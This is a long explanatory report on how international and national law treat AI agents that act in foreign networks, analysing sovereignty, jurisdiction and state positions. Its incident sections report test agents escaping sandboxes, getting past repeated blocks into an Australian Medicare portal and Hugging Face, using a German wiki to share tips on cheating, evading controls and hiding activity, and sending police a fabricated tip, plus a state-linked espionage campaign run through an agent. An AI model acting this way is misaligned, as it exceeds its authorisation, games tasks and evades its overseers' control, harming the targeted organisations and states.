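# The legal status of AI agents acting in foreign networks and jurisdictions

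## What does it mean for an AI agent to act in another country?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on computers for the people who run them, and many of those computers are in other countries. Such acts fall partly under international law, which governs dealings between states, and partly under the national laws of each country involved. Very little of this law was written with agents in mind, and governments still disagree about how some of the older rules apply online.

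An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking its own steps through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares ordinary language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser to order groceries or book a restaurant table.

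Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires only "a degree of autonomy". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as any system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, which includes drones and robots. Under this second definition, a browser agent would qualify if it asked permission only before payments, but not if it asked before every click.

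In law, an agent is a person whom someone else, the principal, has authorised to create legal relations with third parties. Blycha and colleagues note that an AI agent does a similar job, but that the technical definition does not require it to be a person or to hold any legal authority. An AI agent usually involves three parties: the developer, who trains the model; the operator, who runs the agent; and the user, whose task it carries out. One organisation can fill all three roles, as when a laboratory tests its own agent on its own computers.

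### One request, three countries

Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an agent for the cheapest ferry from Osaka to Beppu next Friday. The model runs in a data centre in Virginia, and the ferry company's website runs on a server in Osaka.

The user's words go first to Virginia. There the model, which consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights, turns the text it receives into more text. Some of that output is a command, for example to open a certain web address. The model cannot open anything by itself, so ordinary software around it passes the command to a browser, which sends a request to Osaka. The server returns a page, a refusal, or a password prompt. The software adds this reply to the model's input, and the model produces its next command. This repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until there is an answer to send to Lisbon.

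OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent whose browser runs on a separate computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user has shut their own machine. By default, the agent asks the user before visiting a new website, and it is designed to ask again before making a booking or payment. OpenAI also signs each request the browser sends. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a site's operator can use the signature to check that a request came from ChatGPT, then allow or block it. The signature identifies the service but doesn't show which country the user is in.

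When an AI agent abroad "enters" a network in Japan, it only sends messages to a computer there. The computer responds by looking up a timetable, checking a password or, in a worse case, running a command that its owner never meant to accept. A human hacker working from abroad enters the network in the same way.

The weights normally stay in the home country too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an internal testing environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so somebody could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. This may not always hold. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026 on models that may be able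 to copy themselves and run without a data centre. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and those models already run wherever somebody installs them. If an agent's weights were on a machine in Osaka, the agent would be in Japan in a much fuller sense, and Japanese police could seize it.

"Virginia" is also a simplification. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page of technical documentation, says that by default the model may run in any available geography. Customers can restrict it to the United States for a price 10% higher on current models. The setting applies to each request separately, so two steps of one task could run in different countries. Customers can also keep the tools on their own infrastructure, so the machine that contacts Osaka may be far from the machine that holds the weights. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* likewise treats where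 a customer's data is stored and where the model runs as separate choices.

A lawyer could therefore locate an agent in several places. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the place where the system operates, the location of its servers, the locations of its developer, deployer and user, and the location of the people it affects. It leaves open who should choose among these. Two labels are enough for most purposes: the home state, from whose territory an agent is developed or run, and the target state, in whose territory the affected computers are located. There can be more than one home state. The target state is usually easier to identify, although a website on a cloud service can also be spread over several countries.

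### Six acts

Much of the legal argument depends on what the message makes the computer in Osaka do. Six acts cover most of the possibilities, ordered roughly from least to most serious.

1. Reading a public page. The agent opens the ferry timetable, which anyone may see.
2. Ignoring a site's refusal of bots. The ferry company has posted a notice in a standard file telling automated visitors to keep off the timetable, and the agent fetches it anyway.
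3. Scanning for flaws. The agent sends the booking server a series of test requests to find out which software it runs and whether a known hole is open.
4. Logging in with a user's credentials. The user supplies a password, and the agent changes a booking inside the user's own account.
5. Getting past an access control. The agent exploits a flaw to open a page reserved for the company's staff.
6. Altering data or disrupting a system. The agent deletes a stranger's reservation to free a cabin, or sends so many requests that the site goes down.

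The order is only rough. Many site owners would mind a scan more than an agent logging in for a customer, and the login is awkward because the customer has agreed to it but the site may not have. In March 2026 a US federal court ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop. The lawyer Zefang Wu discusses the case as a conflict with the US computer-crime statute. An agent can also move up the list during a single task, without any new instruction. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 when its task was to find figures on medicine spending.

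### Two layers of law, and an agent in neither

International law binds states in their dealings with each other. According to the Just Security article *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it forbids governments from using agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs, but it does not bind companies. Partnership on AI's policy paper *AI Agents & Global Governance* says, more carefully, that it does not bind companies *directly*. Treaties often require states to regulate companies, and individuals can be held responsible under international law for a few crimes, such as genocide. But no general international rule forbids a private company from breaking into a foreign server.

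National law fills that gap, binding people and companies through computer crime statutes, contract law, data protection law and the ordinary law of damages. In the fifth act, the agent opens the ferry company's staff page. If the user in Lisbon is a private person, Japanese prosecutors can consider whether the user or the operator committed an offence under Japanese law, and the ferry company can consider suing. The governments may have nothing to discuss unless Japan maintains that Portugal or the United States should have prevented the break-in. If the user is instead an intelligence officer on duty, the same messages to Osaka are the act of a state, and Japan may have a complaint against that state in addition to any case against the officer.

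The agent itself is not a subject of law in either layer, because it lacks legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Companies have legal personhood, but Blycha and colleagues find that no legal system has yet given it to an AI. The nearest thing they identify is the recognition that Wyoming and the Marshall Islands give to organisations run partly by code, and that status belongs to the organisation, not to any program inside it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case over wrong information from an airline's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

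Some proposals would make AI agents legal persons. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, reports the argument that personhood might fill gaps in accountability, but also notes that the European Commission rejected the idea and that comprehensive reviews of the doctrine find current systems do not qualify. Punishment would also be difficult, since a court cannot jail a program or fine one that owns nothing. For now, according to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), an AI cannot be sued, and its owner is responsible. This works as long as the owner can be found. The same paper uses the possibility of "orphan" systems, with nobody behind them, to argue for giving the AI itself some default status. Few agents are orphans today, because someone is generally paying for the computers they run on.

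Another objection is that personhood matters less than lawyers suppose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls agents de facto subjects of law because an agent taking real actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, however courts classify it. This is a fair point about behaviour and useful to anyone designing an agent, but it does not settle who the defendant would be. The "legal status" of an agent abroad therefore means both whether its actions were lawful and which person, company or state has to answer for them.

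### Terms from international law

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory, including authority over the computers there. No government denies that states have sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether violating it is enough to make a cyber intrusion a breach of international law. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) traces the dispute to a trade-off between states' protection from foreign intrusions and their freedom to carry out their own.

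Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people and conduct. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to apply a law to conduct, and it can extend abroad. For example, Japan may make it a crime for someone in Lisbon to break into a server in Osaka. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out the law by arrest, search or seizure. It normally stops at the border, so Japanese police cannot raid a data centre in Virginia without American consent.

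Attribution is the legal step that treats conduct as the act of a state, typically because an official carried it out or because the state directed whoever did. It is separate from the technical work of identifying who was behind an intrusion. Investigators may use server logs to trace an intrusion to Virginia and still not know whether any government was involved.

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity on its territory from harming other states. Whether this duty applies in cyberspace is disputed, and Just Security says that international law "arguably" imposes it for agents. If it does apply, a state could breach it by failing to take reasonable steps against an intrusion, even if the intrusion was not the state's own act.

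A sub-threshold operation is a cyber operation whose effects fall short of a use of force or an armed attack, the levels at which the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence apply. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, observes that most cyber activity is sub-threshold. The first five acts on the list are too, as is nearly every instance of the sixth. An agent that killed patients by shutting down a hospital's power supply could be an exception.

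### Where the rules are written down

States make international law mainly by treaty and custom. Custom is a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. No treaty sets out how sovereignty or due diligence works in cyberspace, so lawyers piece the rules together from three kinds of text, none of which is binding in itself.

The Articles on State Responsibility are the most authoritative source. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, finished them in 2001. They set out when conduct counts as a state's own, what a state must do after a wrongful act (above all, stop it and repair the damage) and how an injured state may respond. The General Assembly took note of the articles and commended them to governments, but states have never turned them into a treaty. International courts nonetheless regularly treat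 many of them as statements of customary law, which binds every state without a treaty. A few articles are more contested. The text is general and has no special provisions for computers.

The Tallinn Manual is about computers, and has less authority. A group of international lawyers wrote its rules and commentary at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in the Estonian capital. The first edition came out in 2013. The second, Tallinn Manual 2.0, was directed by the American law professor Michael Schmitt and came out in 2017, adding operations below the level of armed force. The CCDCOE states that the book represents only its authors' views, and not those of NATO, the centre or any state, although people often call it NATO's manual. Governments and scholars cite it because it is thorough and because the commentary records where the experts disagreed. It predates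 today's AI agents by several years.

National positions are governments' own statements of how they think international law applies in cyberspace. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says they foster transparency at home and abroad. A position does not bind other states, but it is evidence of what one government believes the law to be. Customary international law depends on such beliefs as well as on state practice, so a position can outweigh the Tallinn Manual where the two differ.

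The first positions on how international law applies in cyberspace date from 2012, and most have appeared since about 2018. A Council of Europe document counts 35 states and two international organisations that have issued one in some form. By early 2026, 17 NATO members had done so, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, and the EU had adopted a common declaration for all its member states in November 2024. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published theirs before the last session of a UN working group on the subject in 2025. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* summarises UN discussions in which delegations broadly agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace but differed over how to interpret particular principles. The 35 states make up under a fifth of the UN's 193 members.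 Counting the countries covered only by a joint EU or African Union text raises the share a good deal, but those texts are compromises, and it is not always clear how far each member would go on its own.

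## What have AI agents already done in foreign networks?

In 2026, agents that American AI companies were training or testing entered computers without permission, including some Australian government computers. The companies say these intrusions were unintended. People have also used agents to break in deliberately, and Anthropic has linked one such campaign to the Chinese state.

The June 2026 intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal has the fullest public record. It is the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

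### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the public can look up figures such as spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the information on the portal non-sensitive at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

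In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account of what followed. OpenAI was giving the model research questions on many subjects, similar to those a user might ask, and expected it to answer from published statistics. One task, which did not call for breaking into any system, was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, an Australian state.

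The agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate government agency, then got into the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on Friday 19 June. Its timeline is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. He said the agent was repeatedly blocked before it found a way around the blocks.

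OpenAI has given two accounts of what the agent did inside. In the first, an email to Services Australia on 10 September, its security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The team had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (passwords, keys and other login secrets). It had also found no evidence that the model deleted data or set up ongoing access.

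OpenAI gave the second account 19 days later in a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). As Gibson reproduces it, the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials. It also looked through technical information and source code, still searching for the spending figure. The two accounts conflict on credentials. The later one is probably more reliable, because OpenAI had more time to investigate and little reason to make its conduct look worse.

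Both accounts agree that OpenAI found no sign of access to anyone's medical records. On 24 September Albanese reported no evidence that the incident had affected any individual or compromised the wider Services Australia network. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the system was not compromised in any way. That is hard to reconcile with an agent running commands and writing files on the server. Albanese's narrower statement about the wider network fits the evidence better.

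How much a lack of evidence means depends on how thorough the search was, which outsiders cannot yet judge here. On 10 November, Albanese released 18 recommendations from a government review, but the government kept the findings private, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents involving AI.

### Other Australian sites

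OpenAI's apology covers three other Australian government bodies, and what its agents did there was less clearly an intrusion.

At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded aggregate statistics, some through outside browsing and download services, and directly queried the data behind charts. The material appears to have been public. Separate attempts to bypass access controls failed. OpenAI did not at first disclose the incident because, it said, the activity "seemed consistent with public access" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). That explanation fits the downloads but not the failed bypass attempts.

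An OpenAI model used the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research's public crime map to research public crime figures, and the system also returned configuration details, operational logs and other technical information. OpenAI says the model did not access individuals' crime records. In Victoria, agents queried the health department's reporting system and retrieved aggregate survey statistics and the system's configuration. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the department's access policies.

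Within days of the apology, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service, and it has given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Some coverage made these incidents sound worse than they were. Geelan's (2026) headline, *Another AI hack as Altman's OpenAI steals NSW government data*, alleges theft, but the article describes an agent accessing public information on a state government web application. On those facts, the agent only read a public page, which is the mildest of the six acts.

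### How Australia found out

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion when it happened. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began to look back over billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It came across the Australian activity during that review. The main dates, in Australian time, are these:

- 19 June: the agent enters the Medicare portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
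- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: the agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check of the inbox.
- 14 September: after the weekend, staff start testing whether the flaw is real.
- 15 September: they confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.
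- 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.
- 22 September: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
- 24 September: Albanese makes the incident public.

OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the incident before it told anyone in Australia. It says it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the intrusion to the email, but it uses the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the email. The interval was 83 days in either country's time.

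The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody at Services Australia took up the offer for 12 days. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident. Once senior officials knew, some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". Kwon also said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would notify affected parties immediately, even if it had only partial information. The company has since blocked live internet access in the research environments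 involved.

The delay on both sides matters for the law because a state cannot protest, investigate or ask another government for help over an intrusion it does not know about. Australia learned of this one from OpenAI, the company responsible, and apparently would not have found it otherwise. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who considered the main lesson of the case to be how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the intrusion.

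### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble in Europe. From May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that its readers can edit, and turned it into a message board for other agents. The messages included advice on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding the agents' activity.

Two American researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers published their report on 4 September, and Reuters covered it in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran under the headline *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*.

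The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is fairly strong. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone can choose a username. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. More tellingly, OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI first replied that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Within days it admitted that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

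There is no sign that OpenAI wanted any of this. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely", and a company would have little reason to want its own models to share ways to evade its controls. Some investigators at OpenAI wanted to examine this wider pattern of activity more closely. Four people told Reuters that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

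The wiki case differs from the Medicare one because the site invited edits. The agents apparently did not have to get past an access control to write on it, yet they altered far more data than the agent in the Medicare portal did. The target state is also less certain. Reuters calls DseWiki a German website, but a site in German may run on a server in another country.

### Hugging Face, Canada and Anthropic's tests

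The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose site AI developers use to store and share code, involved two OpenAI models and went undetected for more than a week. Hugging Face announced the hack, but OpenAI did not confirm until five days later that its own agents were responsible. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI considers this its most significant incident so far.

Both companies are American, so the known facts involve no foreign state. But while the attacker was unknown, readers of the announcement could not have told whether it was a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or another American company's software. A government faces the same problem when it finds an intruder in its network. If OpenAI had stayed silent, people could easily have suspected a foreign state.

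AI agents tried to get into a Library and Archives Canada website on 8 May and 9 June, according to the AI research firm Transluce (Dunya News, *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026). Canada saw no indication of any compromise (BNN Bloomberg, *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026). Transluce noted that the tactics resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company (The Jerusalem Post, *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*). If another developer's agents were responsible, their home state is unknown.

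OpenAI's agents also tried to breach the US Department of Education's website over the summer, but failed. They copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, without authorisation from their trainers.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that these intrusions happened during testing and that Google's Gemini model had also hacked several systems. Anthropic has not named the organisations, so the public cannot tell whether any of them is outside the United States. In October it disclosed that a Claude model, during a test, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model used the police's own tip form, so it did not need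 to break into any system. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used Claude against such systems, because the company does not retain some customers' data. A developer can search its own test records but may have no record of what its customers' agents did abroad. The known cases are therefore better evidence of what agents do in laboratories than of what they do in general use.

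### Agents that people sent to break in

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had stopped a spying campaign carried out largely through Claude Code, its coding agent. It had noticed the activity in mid-September. The operators targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them, where they took data and left ways to get back in.

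Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

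Anthropic said with high confidence that the operators were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It did not publish the technical data outsiders would need to check this, so the claim rests mostly on Anthropic's word. Because the attackers were using its own product, the company had unusually direct evidence of how they worked, but seeing their instructions to an agent does not by itself establish who employed them.

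In a more recent case, the link to a state is much weaker. A Chinese-speaking attacker used Claude agents and ARTEX, an AI tool that tests a system's security by attacking it, against South Korean banks. Bot Mutiny, citing the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that researchers found Claude Code session histories in directories the attacker had left open. The attacker's language is weak evidence of nationality and no evidence of working for a government.

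In both cases, the people behind the agent wanted the intrusion and supplied the target and purpose. Anthropic made the model but did not want the intrusion. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so there was no outside customer to blame.

### The cases compared

The table below classifies the main incidents and lists the home state before the target state. Entries where nobody is listed as having intended an intrusion rely largely on the companies' own descriptions, though the tasks OpenAI has described and the outside research on the wiki are consistent with them.

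| Incident | Who gave the task | Who intended the intrusion | States involved | Which acts occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody | United States; Australia | Getting past an access control; altering data, by writing files |
| Institute of Health and Welfare, June 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody | United States; Australia | Reading public pages; failed attempts to get past access controls |
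| New South Wales crime map and Victorian health reporting, June 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody | United States; Australia | Reading public data; possibly getting past an access control |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Nobody | United States; probably Germany | Altering data |
| Library and Archives Canada, May and June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Canada | Failed attempts to get past access controls |
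| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody | United States only | Getting past an access control |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic | Nobody | United States; target states not public | Getting past an access control |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | The group | United States and probably China; several target states | Scanning for flaws; getting past access controls; altering systems |
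| South Korean banks, 2026 | A Chinese-speaking attacker | The attacker | United States and perhaps others; South Korea | Attempted break-ins, extent unclear |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. A small test file on the Medicare server altered data only technically and apparently disrupted nothing, whereas 15,000 edits could ruin a small wiki. The espionage campaign has two likely home states because the developer is American and the operators were probably working from China. In the Victorian case, whether the agent read public data or got past an access control depends on rules that the health agency set for its own system, and an agent in the United States may have had no way to know them.

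## Does entering a foreign network violate sovereignty?

Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign network violates sovereignty, and the outcome of a case like the Medicare one would depend on which government's standard applied. If a foreign state's own staff had entered the portal as OpenAI's agent did, they would have violated Australia's sovereignty by the African Union's standard but not by the United Kingdom's. Australia has not published a test.

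On the usual view, only states can violate sovereignty. The African Union limits violations to acts attributable to a state, and Romania wrote in 2021 that an intrusion with no state behind it is a matter for criminal law. The CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a page of an online toolkit, reproduces passages from 24 governments' positions up to 2022 and notes some disagreement over whether private actors can violate sovereignty on their own. OpenAI's intrusion was therefore probably not a violation, whatever the threshold. But armies, police forces and intelligence services can also run agents, and their intrusions could be violations. None of the 24 governments set a separate test for software that chooses its own steps.

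### Is there a rule to break?

Governments accept that sovereignty applies online but disagree over whether violating it is unlawful in itself. Some treat sovereignty only as a principle behind international law's rules against force and coercive intervention, so a state complaining of a hack would have to show that the hack broke one of those rules. Most also treat sovereignty as a rule in its own right, so a hack can be unlawful even if it involved no force or coercion.

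The United Kingdom is the main government in the first group. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that he was "not persuaded" that a specific rule for cyberspace followed from the general principle of sovereignty. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) takes the same position, arguing that any prohibition must be clearly established in custom or treaty and that the general concept of sovereignty is too unclear to provide one.

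That leaves non-intervention, which requires coercion. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, listed operations that could qualify, such as stopping hospital computers from working or disrupting an election count. She did not list covert entry that leaves everything running. She also said it was important that democratic states could lawfully use offensive cyber capabilities, which Britain has in its National Cyber Force. The British government therefore has a practical reason to prefer its reading, though that does not make the reading wrong.

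The Netherlands and Japan rely on *Nicaragua v. United States*, a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The court found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and, separately, that it had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying over its territory. If overflights can violate sovereignty apart from any intervention, respect for sovereignty must be a rule of its own. A British lawyer could reply that a message to a server, unlike an aircraft, does not physically enter a country.

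The answer depends largely on which side has the burden of proof. Britain wants proof that states have extended the sovereignty rule to computers, whereas Brazil argued in 2021 that respect for sovereignty is a general rule and that there is too little state practice or legal belief to support an exception for computers. Brazil's argument is stronger, because states have agreed that existing international law applies online without re-adopting each rule. But it shows only that some rule applies, and does little to settle how serious an intrusion must be to break it.

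The United States has not taken a side. In 2016 it held that remote operations on computers in another country are not unlawful in themselves, most clearly where they have no effects or trivial ones. Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2020 that there was not enough consistent state practice to show a general prohibition. In 2021 the government accepted that an operation could violate international law "in certain circumstances", even if it was neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention, but it has not specified those circumstances. Israel is also undecided. In its 2020 statement, on the Cyber Policy Portal, it said it was unclear whether remote operations for purposes such as national defence violate territorial sovereignty.

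### The two routes in the Tallinn Manual

Under Rule 4 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Many governments that accept this rule start from the manual's version of it. According to the manual, an operation can violate sovereignty either by infringing the other state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions.

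Whether a remote operation violates sovereignty on territorial grounds depends on its effects. Physical damage is the clearest case, and Norway gives the example of an operation against a petrochemical plant's control system that causes a malfunction and then a fire. The experts also agreed that a loss of function counts if someone has to repair or replace physical components, but they disagreed about whether it counts if a computer needs only new software. Canada considers that an operation requiring a reboot or a reinstalled operating system is likely not a violation.

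The experts reached no consensus on whether operations that cause less than a loss of function violate sovereignty. Such operations include planting malware, altering data without further consequences and causing a short outage. Most of what AI agents did in foreign networks in 2026 would fall into this category or a less serious one.

An operation can also violate sovereignty by interfering with a government's functions or usurping them, even if it damages no machine. Interference means obstructing the government's work. Norway's examples include deleting data in a way that interferes with social services, elections or tax collection, and it adds that the interference need not be coercive. Usurpation means doing the government's work in its place, as when one country's police investigate in another without permission.

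Governments disagree about which online activities usurp another state's authority. The Netherlands notes that states have traditionally treated cross-border investigation without consent as a violation, but that opinion is divided on what qualifies. Canada holds that remote activity carried out from its own territory is not an exercise of enforcement power abroad if its effects there are negligible. The African Union's position is that a state may not exercise enforcement authority in another state's territory in response to unlawful cyber activity, even if doing so causes no harm. If police used an AI agent to collect evidence from a foreign server, the purpose could therefore matter more than any effect on the server.

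### Where unauthorised access is enough

On 29 January 2024, the African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted the clearest statement of a low threshold for violating sovereignty. The CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* states in paragraph 16 that "any unauthorized access by a State" to infrastructure in another state's territory is unlawful. It expressly rejects a *de minimis* threshold, below which harm would be too small to count. The African Union says its Assembly later endorsed the position.

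The African Union objects to a rule that allows harmless intrusions because it would mostly benefit the states best able to carry them out. It quotes the International Court of Justice's warning in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a claimed right of intervention would "be reserved for the most powerful States". Britain had claimed that right after sweeping mines from Albanian waters without permission. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls the African approach "pure" sovereignty, as opposed to "relative" sovereignty, under which an intrusion must cross a threshold to count as a violation.

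Garcia makes a related case for broader protection in *Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*. States with weak cybersecurity suffer more from attacks, yet she says current law covers only attacks with physical effects like those of war. Her reading of the law is too narrow, because Canada and Norway both recognise violations with no physical damage, even though neither accepts the African threshold. Her concern about inequality still applies to quiet intrusions, which the two countries' tests largely leave out.

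The African Union has 55 members, and its joint text may go further than some of them would alone. Kenya, for example, praised sovereignty in its 2021 statement but set no threshold for a violation in the passage the CCDCOE reproduces. The union encourages its members to publish their own positions.

France had taken a similar but less consistent position in 2019. In one passage, its Ministry of the Armies wrote that any state cyberattack on French digital systems, or any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means, "constitutes a breach of sovereignty". Elsewhere it wrote that unauthorised penetration of French systems "may constitute, at the least," such a breach. The first wording is firmer, but "cyberattack" could mean something more than entry. France assesses the gravity of each breach when it decides how to respond, so a low threshold for finding a breach doesn't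 commit it to a strong response.

Iran and Austria also lean towards a low threshold. Iran's armed forces stated in 2020 that unlawful intrusion into public or private systems may violate sovereignty. Kurosaki reports that Austria's 2024 position extends this to industrial espionage by computer. Brazil treats intercepting telecommunications as a violation of sovereignty, whether or not it amounts to intervention.

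Whether China considers unauthorized entry alone a violation of sovereignty depends on how one English sentence in its position is read. The sentence lists possible violations, beginning with "unauthorized penetration" into another state's networks and continuing with "causing disruption or damage". Entry is enough if these are separate items, but harm is also required if the second phrase describes the first. Reading them as separate items is more natural, partly because the sentence goes on to mention undermining a state's exclusive sovereign rights.

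Russia's position is harder to determine. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) groups it with China as an advocate of strict national control over digital infrastructure, and Russia's Information Security Doctrine commits it to protecting its "information sovereignty". But the doctrine states a policy aim and is a poor guide to when Russia considers a foreign intrusion unlawful, because a government can want firm control over its own networks without having defined that threshold.

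### Where there must be some effect

Germany, the Netherlands and Canada accept the rule but do not treat every intrusion as a violation. Under Germany's 2021 position, physical harm is a violation and, in some cases, so is a substantial impairment that affects only software. Negligible physical effects and impairments below a certain level are not enough by themselves. Harm to critical infrastructure may indicate a violation, but Germany doesn't treat it as decisive, partly because states have no common definition of such infrastructure.

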